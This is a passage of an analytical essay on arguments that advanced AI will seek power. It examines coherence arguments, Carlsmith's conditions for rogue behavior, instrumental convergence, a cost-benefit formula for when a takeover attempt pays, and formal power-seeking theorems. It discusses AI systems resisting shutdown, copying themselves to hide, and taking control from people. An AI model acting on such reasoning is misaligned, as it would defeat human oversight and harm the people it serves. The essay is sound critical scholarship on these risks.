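The agent accepts each swap and ends up holding tea again, but with $3 less. The trader can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, until the agent runs out of money.

An agent that assigned each drink a fixed number, called its utility, and always preferred the higher number would be safe from this pump. Circular preferences would require u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(tea), which no numbers satisfy. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends the idea to gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

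EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. According to coherence arguments, an agent that departs from this pattern is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does strictly better. A sufficiently intelligent AI would presumably notice and fix the problem. The fear is that it would then be a utility maximizer, with a maximizer's interest in power.

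### Every behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this conclusion is nearly empty. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), points out that any behavior whatsoever maximizes some utility function. To construct one, let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, let a be an action it could take next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

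Whatever the system does, it gets the highest possible score at that step. (If we add up the scores over time, the construction needs a small repair. A system that switches itself off after one step would score only 1, and it could score more by staying on. The repair is to give an entire history a score of 1 if every action in it is one the system would take, and 0 if any action isn't.)

By this standard, a robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximizer. So is the agent with circular preferences, because its utility function can give the highest score to a life spent trading drinks in circles and paying to do so. Neither has any reason to seek power. The robot's utility function only rewards it for doing what it was going to do anyway, whereas an agent that wants to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply.

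Coherence regains some content if we restrict what the utility function can be about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world in which each action has a single predictable result, and assigns value only to the state of the world at one final time. Some behavior then no longer makes sense. For example, suppose that a system can reach either of two final states, X and Y, from either of two starting points, and that it goes to X from the first and to Y from the second. If one state is more valuable, the choice that leads to the other is a mistake. Both choices are optimal only if X and Y have the same value, in which case every choice is optimal.

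This is a good answer to the charge that coherence arguments are trivial, but it depends on the system caring only about how things turn out. A theorem that starts from goals about the future can't explain why AI systems would have such goals. The explanation would have to come from facts about how people build AI. Training that rewards systems for results is one reason to expect some concern for outcomes, since a system that trades in circles will rarely earn much reward. But the same training can also reward honesty or punish violence, and a system with both kinds of motivation would not be the pure maximizer of the theorem.

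The premise about exploitation is also open to question. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines a simple argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and an agent can only do that by acting this way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks the way it fails can teach us about how to model advanced AI.

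In the drinks example, the agent could escape the money pump without becoming a maximizer by keeping its circular preferences but refusing any trade that would leave it with less money and a worse drink than it had at some earlier point. It would pay $1 to swap its tea for juice, which it prefers, but then turn down the coffee, because it likes coffee less than the tea it started with. The trader would make $1 instead of $300. And if nobody ever offers the agent such a sequence of trades, it loses nothing by being exploitable in principle.

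### A push toward coherence

Coherence arguments could still bear on how likely goal-directed behavior is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require such behavior. But Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments only have to show that some kinds of behavior are more likely, without ruling any out. An agent with weak and conflicting goals that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to become more consistent, and an agent that does so repeatedly may move toward maximization.

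How strong this push is and where it leads are empirical questions. In her 2022 essay, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices its inconsistency about oranges and pears and corrects it by valuing them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are as incoherent as before. She suspects that helpful corrections are more common than useless ones like this. The push may be absent in a system like the household robot, which never examines its own preferences.

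Coherence arguments give some support to the prediction that AI systems with goals will pursue them more consistently as they become more capable, but almost none to the prediction that AI systems will have goals at all.

### The 2025 prerequisites

In 2021, Carlsmith avoided relying on utility maximization but didn't say how much coherence dangerous power-seeking would require. His 2025 essay does. Carlsmith now lists four conditions on an AI's agency for the most typical kind of "rogue" behavior, his term for problematic and unintended power-seeking:

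1. *Agentic planning*: the AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
2. *Planning-driven behavior*: planning actually produces its behavior in the case at hand.
3. *Adequate execution coherence*: its later behavior is consistent enough that it carries out the plan it chose, instead of abandoning or undermining it.
4. *Consideration of rogue options*: the plans it considers include one for seeking power.

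The AI must also care at least somewhat about causing certain outcomes, and it must care about what happens over a long enough period for power to be worth acquiring. More computing power might help with a coding task, but hacking into other machines to get it makes little sense if the task is due in ten minutes. The requirement to care about outcomes excludes the system that wanders through fire exits, unless it also has another goal that power would serve.

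People often lack execution coherence. Carlsmith's example, also used in the earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Long plans require more of it than short ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of abandoning its plan at each step, and can't resume it, the agent will complete a ten-step plan about 90% of the time, a hundred-step plan about 37%, and a thousand-step plan about 0.004%. Real agents can often resume a plan after a lapse, as people do with exercise, but a secret bid for power may be harder to resume, since a single lapse could expose it.

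Carlsmith concedes part of the objection by making these conditions explicit, since an AI system could fail to meet them. Critics were right that the 2021 definition of agentic planning left something out. A system could satisfy that definition and still drop its plans halfway through, so planning ability alone isn't enough to predict a sustained effort to gain power.

They also answer the stronger claim that the argument needs a coherent agent in the economist's sense. Execution coherence concerns a single plan and doesn't require consistent preferences about everything else. The agent with circular preferences about drinks could steal a password, copy itself to another server and hide there, as long as those preferences didn't interfere with the plan. This version of the argument doesn't rely on coherence arguments, so Shah's and Bales's criticisms of them don't undermine it.

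Carlsmith's argument relies on commercial incentives. AI companies want systems that can complete a week-long coding project or help run a business, and such systems need planning, follow-through and some concern for results. He thinks that existing agents already have these properties, "at least in weak forms". He finds it harder to tell whether they consider rogue options or care about outcomes over long enough periods. He also expects that AI systems could do a great deal of useful work without having all the dangerous properties.

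This argument is better than the one from money pumps, but it mainly supports coherence in the work that companies pay for. An agent might stick to an assigned project for a week because its training rewarded that, and still be erratic in pursuing anything its developers didn't ask for. A plan to seize power would also compete with the assigned work for the agent's time, and the agent would have to keep returning to the plan without the training that made it dependable at its job. Coherence in carrying out assigned work is some evidence of coherence in carrying out a plan to seize power, but how much depends on whether the ability is general. Experiments that measure coherence in models are relevant to that question.

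Adding execution coherence to the definition of an APS system makes two of the six premises, Possibility and Incentives, harder to establish, while leaving it out should lower the estimates for two others, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment.

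## Whether the step from goals to power-seeking is true by definition

An AI system may make and carry out plans toward objectives its designers didn't want, but the six-premise argument applies to it only if it also seeks power. Carlsmith supports this step with instrumental convergence, the thesis that an APS system planning toward bad objectives will, by default, seek power on some physically possible input. Critics suspect that most of this thesis follows from the definitions of "power" and "agentic planning", and that it only looks like a discovery about AI.

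We can write the reasoning in four lines:

1. Power is the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective.
2. So power would help an APS system achieve its objectives.
3. An APS system is in a position to recognize this.
4. So an APS system with bad objectives will, by default, seek power in unintended ways.

### Power as whatever helps

Line 1 is a definition, and line 2 nearly follows from it. Carlsmith writes that power is useful "almost by definition", and the "almost" matters because what helps many agents with many objectives may not help a particular agent with a particular objective. For example, a system whose only goal is to be switched off by noon has no use for a power supply that lasts until midnight.

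Defining power also doesn't establish that anything fits the definition. If every agent needed something different, nothing would count as power. Carlsmith rightly treats it as an empirical fact that money, energy, computing power and social influence help with a very wide range of objectives. Hardly anyone would dispute that these resources are so widely useful.

He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned anything directly for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to get in by using a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. This is evidence that agents can learn to control resources as a means to another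 goal. However, as Carlsmith notes, the trainers weren't trying to discourage this behavior, and the rewards didn't penalize it.

The definition of power also covers much more than the argument needs. A library card, a good reputation and knowledge of chemistry all help with many objectives, but none of them amounts to control over other people. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". That name would make it easier to see that line 2 is harmless. Premises 4 and 5 concern options that an AI system gains at people's expense, such as the option to keep running after they try to switch it off. Whether a system's useful options conflict with human control depends on its objectives and surroundings, so such a conflict doesn't follow from the definition of power.

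### A prediction built into the definitions

Most of the dispute concerns line 4. Carlsmith spells out the prediction behind it. We should expect a system to seek power in a given situation, by default, if:

- it would be planning toward problematic objectives in that situation
- seeking power there would promote those objectives
- the models it plans with put it in a position to recognize this

He tried to build the validity, or "something like" it, of this kind of prediction into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness.

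If "agentic planning" is defined strictly, so that planners reliably take any useful route to their objectives, line 4 follows almost automatically, but fewer systems qualify. A looser definition covers many systems but leaves open whether they would seek power.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 advanced AI systems all plan in the loose sense, and 30 of them also plan in the strict sense. If 90% of the strict planners and 10% of the others would seek power given the chance, there would be 27 + 7 = 34 power-seekers.

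| Meaning of "agentic planning" | Systems that qualify | Share that would seek power | Power-seekers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Loose throughout | 100 | 34% | 34 |
| Loose when counting systems, strict when predicting behavior | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The strict definition excludes seven power-seekers, while the loose one includes them all but yields a much weaker generalization. Both are legitimate, but the last row is not, and it exaggerates the danger by a factor of more than two and a half.

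Garfinkel, who told Open Philanthropy that he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report, suggested a definition that avoids the problem. He would define an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. This definition concerns only what the system can work out. The challenge for developers is then to build systems that could figure out how to seize power but choose not to.

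Carlsmith liked that framing of the challenge but had two objections to Garfinkel's definition. It would include systems that generate plans but don't use them to pursue any objective. It would also exclude systems that would be formidable today but would gain little power in a future where everyone has better defenses, and he wanted to count those. The first objection is fair, but a definition could exclude mere plan generators without also assuming that planners seize whatever power would help them. Garfinkel's definition has the advantage that nobody could mistake it for an argument that the system will choose power.

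### The planner that never considers seizing power

Carlsmith answers the charge of circularity by arguing that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that could be false. He uses the example of the grid system that never considers seeking power to show this.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the prediction he built into his definitions. The grid system plans toward a problematic objective, and its models put it in a position to recognize that power would promote that objective, yet it doesn't seek power. The definition of agentic planning can guarantee the prediction only if it excludes the grid system, in which case the system is no longer a counterexample.

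The phrases "something like" and "by default" allow for exceptions, so Carlsmith doesn't contradict himself. But the argument then depends on how common those exceptions are, which is not a matter of definition. Their frequency depends largely on training, which Carlsmith expects to select strongly against any power-seeking that trainers can observe, and perhaps against thinking about power-seeking.

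The claim can also become circular in another way. Carlsmith also imagines a grid system that does consider seizing power but rates such plans very low. In his footnotes, he grants that this can be hard to distinguish from never considering them, and that a habit of ruling out certain plans may be best understood as part of a system's objectives. Someone could then dismiss any counterexample by saying that, whenever a system passed up a chance to gain power, power wouldn't have promoted its objectives. The prediction would then be compatible with any behavior, like the utility function Shah constructed.

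To keep the step from being true by definition, we can work out a system's objectives from other evidence before checking whether it seeks power. Carlsmith does something like this when discussing murder. Garfinkel had pointed out that people rarely consider plans that involve killing someone, perhaps because their upbringing successfully discouraged it. Carlsmith replied that murder seldom promotes people's objectives, since most people hate the idea and have many other reasons to avoid it. He predicted that people would consider murder much more often where it does promote their objectives, and suggested that sociopaths in violent, lawless places might be an example. This prediction could turn out to be false, because we can find out how lawless a place is without asking how often its residents think about murder.

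### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar complaint about a different version of the argument for existential risk. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Together, the premises imply that there could be an uncontrollable superintelligence with goals at odds with human existence.

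Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning within the argument. They think the premise about control assumes general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, whereas orthogonality assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine whose goal is to win at Go needs only instrumental intelligence to realize that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. A generally intelligent machine could also consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that if the machine can question its goal, we can't assume that its intelligence is compatible with every goal, and if it can't, they doubt that it is intelligent enough to be an existential risk. They conclude that the argument is invalid as it stands, not that AI is safe.

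A defender of orthogonality can answer that the thesis doesn't limit what a machine can think about or understand. The machine might know exactly why people care about keeping promises and still be motivated only by Go. Similarly, a player can't learn from the rules of chess whether to play ordinary chess or suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

Müller and Cannon reply that if a machine reflects on its goals, the results won't be random. That may be right, but a result can be predictable without being good for people. A machine might reflect on how humans had treated it and decide that they had oppressed it.

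A machine also probably doesn't need to be able to question its goals to escape control. One that outperforms everyone at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could be extremely hard to stop even without that ability.

This last point explains why the complaint mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument. He says the argument depends very little on his use of the word "intelligence", and he defines advanced capabilities by how well a system performs certain tasks. He also doesn't need the full orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligence could have any goal at all. He needs only the claim that the systems companies actually build can end up with bad objectives. The term that can change meaning in his argument is "agentic planning".

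### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Even if we fix the meaning of every term, there is a gap between power being useful to a system and the system going after it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential statement of instrumental convergence covers both. It first says that certain things would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of goals, and then that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a stronger one that he thinks the argument for existential risk needs:

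- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

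Thorstad notes that many authors define instrumental convergence as goal realization alone. Bales and colleagues, for example, describe it as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are *useful* for a wide variety of final goals. On that definition, one can prove instrumental convergence without showing that any agent will pursue those subgoals.

Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents usually have several goals, and may refuse to advance one at the expense of the rest. So a defender of the argument must show both that power would be useful to an AI system and that the system would accept what seizing power does to everyone else.

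The example also shows differences of degree. Thorstad is happy to pursue money by drawing a salary, but far fewer people rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take permanent control of humanity. He thinks most people would find such control unappealing even if they could get it.

An analogy on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, seems to support goal pursuit. The page *Instrumental Convergence* compares AI systems to drivers, who have many possible destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. The comparison rightly suggests that we can predict some of what a system will do without knowing its ultimate goal. But drivers stop for fuel because filling stations sell it at a price they can afford. Hijacking a tanker would get them far more, and very few drivers try. The analogy therefore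 supports the pursuit of modest amounts of power by accepted means, whereas catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that systems will seek far more power by illegitimate means.

The website's reply would presumably be that human drivers care about other people and fear the police, whereas a superintelligence can be expected to be indifferent to us. That may be so, but then the prediction depends mainly on the claim that the system will be indifferent and have nothing to fear, and only slightly on the usefulness of fuel.

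Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, so the answer depends on the alternative. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of achieving its goal if it does nothing, 70% if it cooperates with people, and 50% if it tries to seize power. Trying to seize power promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but sets it back compared with cooperating, which is the comparison that matters for the system's choice.

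Thorstad's strongest claim is slightly too demanding, however. Catastrophic goal pursuit concerns a wide range of agents, each seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Premise 5 requires only that some power-seeking will add up to that result. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that systems might start by seeking somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, without aiming at world domination. Even if people could tolerate the power that any one system took, a hundred such systems could together leave them with too little. The argument therefore doesn't need the full version of catastrophic goal pursuit, but a defender who relies on accumulated power instead has to explain why so many separate systems misbehave and why people don't stop the early ones.

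### Comparing power with the alternatives

Carlsmith recognized in 2021 that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. He noted that it makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, even though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He concluded that whether an agent seeks power depends on its capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. But he didn't specify in his instrumental convergence thesis how these combine.

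Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* examines the thesis using decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. On this approach, listing the benefits of power is never enough to establish the thesis. Carlsmith has since adopted a similar approach. He now says his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs an AI would face, and he credits Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and others with earlier criticisms along these lines.

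Carlsmith's 2025 essay treats the choice as one between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. Besides the chance of success, four things matter, all of them judged from the AI's point of view:

- *Ambition*: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
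- *Satisfaction*: how good its best non-rogue option is.

He illustrates these with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her old life behind and live abroad under a false identity, which makes the money worth less to her. She would also have to lie and steal, and she may quite like her job.

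To turn this into a calculation, let S be the value of success, F the value of failure, C the cost of the path, A the value of the best alternative, and p the probability of success. If the agent pays the path cost whether or not it succeeds, then seeking power is the better option when

pS + (1 − p)F − C > A

or, rearranged (since success is worth more than failure),

p > (A + C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose that success is worth 100, failure −50 and the alternative 60, and that the path costs 10. Then p must be greater than (60 + 10 + 50) / 150 = 0.8, so seeking power pays only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. At even odds, the attempt is worth 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, far less than the 60 available from carrying on as normal. (Carlsmith's 2024 version of the framework counts inhibition only in the cases where the attempt succeeds. That would lower the threshold slightly, to about 79%.)

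Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | more than 80% |
| The alternative is worth 75 | more than 90% |
| The alternative is worth nothing | more than 40% |
| Failure is worth −200 | more than 90% |
| The path costs nothing | more than about 73% |
| The path costs 40 | seeking power never pays |

Power is equally useful in every row, since success is always worth 100. Goal realization therefore holds in every row, but whether goal pursuit holds depends on the other numbers. Thorstad's bank robbery resembles the last row. He imagines getting away with it, so there is no risk of failure, but his scruples outweigh what he would gain.

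Under the formula, the usefulness of power is almost enough on its own to make an AI seek it when success is certain and the attempt requires no sacrifice. The condition then reduces to S > A, so the AI will seek power if it prefers having it even slightly. A system that can take over the world very easily and by many routes is in this situation. Bostrom imagines such a system with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

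A small risk of failure changes the result. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure it has made its paperclip, and world domination would bring this to nearly 100%. If trying to take over carries a 1% risk that people will shut the system down and destroy the paperclip, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests, the attempt lowers its chance of having a paperclip to about 99%, so the system does better not to try.

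The power an agent can actually get may also be worth less to it than power in the abstract. An agent might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want to rule the wasteland left after conquering it with nuclear weapons. Path costs can also be more robust than the classic argument assumes. That argument expects a capable system to find some route to power that none of its inhibitions rules out. Carlsmith replies that if developers had good control over a system's inhibitions, they could block most routes at once by making it averse to lying, hacking, manipulating people, and doing anything they wouldn't approve of. However, developers may not have that control.

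The framework makes instrumental convergence a much better claim by describing how it could be false, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet his conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, but he thinks it is "much less clear" that their incentives will favor going rogue, even if they are superintelligent. The old circularity could also return if people estimated the numbers from the behavior they were trying to predict, since they could explain any system's restraint by assigning it a high path cost after the fact. They would need to estimate the numbers from other evidence, such as the choices the system makes when no power is at stake.

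In the discussion of the 2024 version, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an AI may do very well without taking over. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its labor, grow rich and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. A violent takeover would be risky and wasteful, and other AI systems might resist it along with humans. He added that compromise could remain the better option even as takeover becomes easier. One reply was that a misaligned AI's values would overlap so little with ours that the best peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to it. Another was that a takeover needn't involve violence, since AI systems could persuade people to hand over control or find legal ways to displace them, which would make both the attempt and a failure less damaging to the AI.

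In the example, reducing the value of the alternative from 60 to zero lowers the required chance of success from 80% to 40%. Barnett and his critics could agree on how useful power is and still disagree about whether an AI with a 50% chance of success would try to seize it.

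## What theorems about power-seeking assume

Several researchers have proved that, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best choice is to avoid shutdown or keep its options open. If these proofs applied to real AI systems, they would support the inference that an agent will pursue power because power is useful to it. Whether they apply depends on each theorem's definition of power and its assumptions about where goals come from.

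### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. At each step it chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is there. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

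Let V\*(s) be the total that an optimal agent with reward function R would collect starting from state s. It measures how well an agent with that particular goal can do from there. Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

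Suppose the states' rewards are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in that state forever, and the state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can move to any of nine states and stay there will pick the best one. The highest of nine rewards averages 9/10, so this agent's power is 9/10.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all gave 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, no state would have more power than shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that didn't rely on any one choice of reward functions.

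### Counting rearranged rewards

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares actions by rearranging rewards, so that the same numbers go to different states. In the paper, an action "tends to be optimal" if, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favor that action as favor the alternative.

Suppose that two actions lead to separate regions, and that the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabeling some states would turn every possible future in the smaller region into a possible future in the larger. Turner and colleagues prove that going to the larger region tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Whenever an assignment of rewards to states makes the smaller region better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the larger region better, so the smaller region can't be better under more assignments than the larger one.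 They prove a related result for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. If such an agent has several states in which it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them, including shutdown.

Suppose an agent can move to any of ten final states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 9! = 362,880 of these, or one in ten. In the other nine-tenths, the agent does better by staying on. This is true even if the agent doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake, because shutdown is only one of the ten states.

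Turner and colleagues also show that seeking power isn't optimal by definition. In one example, an agent can take a route that keeps three final states within reach or a route that keeps only two of those three. With random rewards, the first route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3). But it takes longer to reach the two states that both routes share, so it is optimal only a third of the time. Whether seeking power is optimal therefore depends on the layout of the environment as well as on the definition of power.

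### Dreamland

Thorstad questions what such counts mean by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move freely among these states but does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there.

Suppose that Dreamland has 90 states in the small case. There are now 99 final states, and the best one is in Dreamland in 90/99 of the arrangements, or about 91%, whereas shutdown was best in only 10%. But for anyone worried about the agent's behavior, a machine that counts sheep forever is much the same as one that is switched off.

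Thorstad thinks that either response creates a problem for defenders of the theorem. If agents would head for Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and value them alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do, and this applies to the original count too.

The agent would much more plausibly value the states alike. If all 90 must have the same reward, they count as a single state, and Dreamland is best in 10% of arrangements, just as shutdown was. The figure is 91% if we allow the agent to value counting its fortieth sheep very differently from counting its forty-first.

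A defender can reply that the futures open to an AI that stays on differ in ways that are likely to matter to its goals, whereas the futures in which it is switched off do not. This is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about which differences AI systems will care about, and the theorem doesn't prove that assumption.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering humanity. The small case contains no people, and the count would be the same if its nine other states were nine ways of saving whales.

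Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why policies that seek power in their sense disempower others. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument. It helps answer the objection that people could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try to take over.

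This objection damages premise 5 more than premise 4. Carlsmith counts resisting removal as power-seeking, so a theorem about shutdown bears on premise 4 if it applies to real systems. Premise 5 concerns permanent disempowerment, which goes much further than resisting shutdown and depends on what the AI would have to do to people to stay on.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. As Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources among them to maximize the total value it assigns to them. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can gain by using the resources elsewhere. If people live in that region, this is much closer to disempowerment. But the agent drains the region because the model assumes it is indifferent to what happens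 there, and whether AI systems will be indifferent to people is a large part of what the argument has to establish.

### Rewards the agent doesn't have

Suppose we know an agent's rewards and shutdown has the highest one. The agent will shut down, even though nine-tenths of the rearrangements of those rewards would have led it to stay on, because it acts on the rewards it actually has. Thorstad therefore calls the rearrangements motivationally inert. They matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

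Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky to turn out as he did. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, there are 24 ways to assign four values to the four actions, and helping is best in only six. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't make all 24 equally likely.

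Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need to argue that this is hard. A theorem that ignores designers' choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

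The chance that an agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on how often developers fail to train it to accept shutdown. Suppose that whenever they fail, the agent's rewards are a random arrangement like those in the small case, where nine-tenths of arrangements lead it to avoid shutdown. The agent then has a 0.9% chance of avoiding shutdown if they fail 1% of the time, and a 45% chance if they fail half the time. Counting arrangements gives us the nine-tenths, but the failure rate has to come from evidence about training. Using nine-tenths also assumes that failures produce random rewards, whereas a failed attempt to give an agent some goal may well leave it with a similar one.

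### Agents that aren't optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and later work relaxes the assumption that they are. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the optimality assumption and rely instead on a property they call retargetability.

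Some theorems about power-seeking treat a decision-making process as having adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. A simple example comes from Pac-Man, in which the player either dies to a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Suppose the settings value death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Across all the ways to arrange these three values, twice as many favor survival as favor death.

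In general, if n different swaps each redirect the choice, and no two ever lead to the same settings, then the settings that favor the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to 1. The original theorem guaranteed only that they were at least as numerous. For staying on in the small case, the ratio is nine to one, and for entering Dreamland it is ten to one.

The theorem also requires every swap to produce allowed settings. This partly solves the Dreamland problem. If the sheep-counting states must all have the same reward, swapping just one of them with an outside state breaks that rule, and the theorem no longer favors Dreamland. But the requirement also means that applying the theorem to a real system requires some knowledge of which goals the system could have.

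The process doesn't have to be intelligent or even have a goal. Turner and Tadepalli include one that picks a final outcome at random, and in the small case it would avoid shutdown nine times out of ten. By Carlsmith's definitions, this process isn't seeking power, because it has no objectives. The theorem covers more systems than the original partly because it uses a weaker sense of "seek".

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, agents will become more retargetable, and rewards will be able to steer them toward outcomes that require power in the real world. They draw on the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. The learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could direct it to treasure elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, so rewards can probably direct it to many more places. The speculation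 seems plausible, but an agent that responded so well to its rewards should also respond to a high reward for shutting down. Such rewards may be rare among all possible rewards and still be easy for a developer to choose. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, keep optimality but drop the assumption that an agent pursues the rewards used to train it. They suppose instead that it learns some goal for which its behavior in training was optimal. Many goals may meet this condition. For example, in the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end, so an agent could do equally well by pursuing the coin or the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went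 to the end.

Changing a goal's rewards for states that never came up in training doesn't affect how well the goal fits that training, so we can rearrange those rewards freely. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach n states that it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favor carrying on. For n = 9, this is again 90%.

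This result is more relevant because it concerns the goals a trained agent might have. But it needs strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope future work will relax. The agent's goal must be drawn at random from all the goals consistent with its training, and the agent must be unable to return to any state it visited in training. CoinRun gives little support for the first assumption. If the agent's rewards in the altered levels had been random, it would have had no particular reason to run to the end. Its mistake was systematic, and someone who had studied the training levels could have predicted it.

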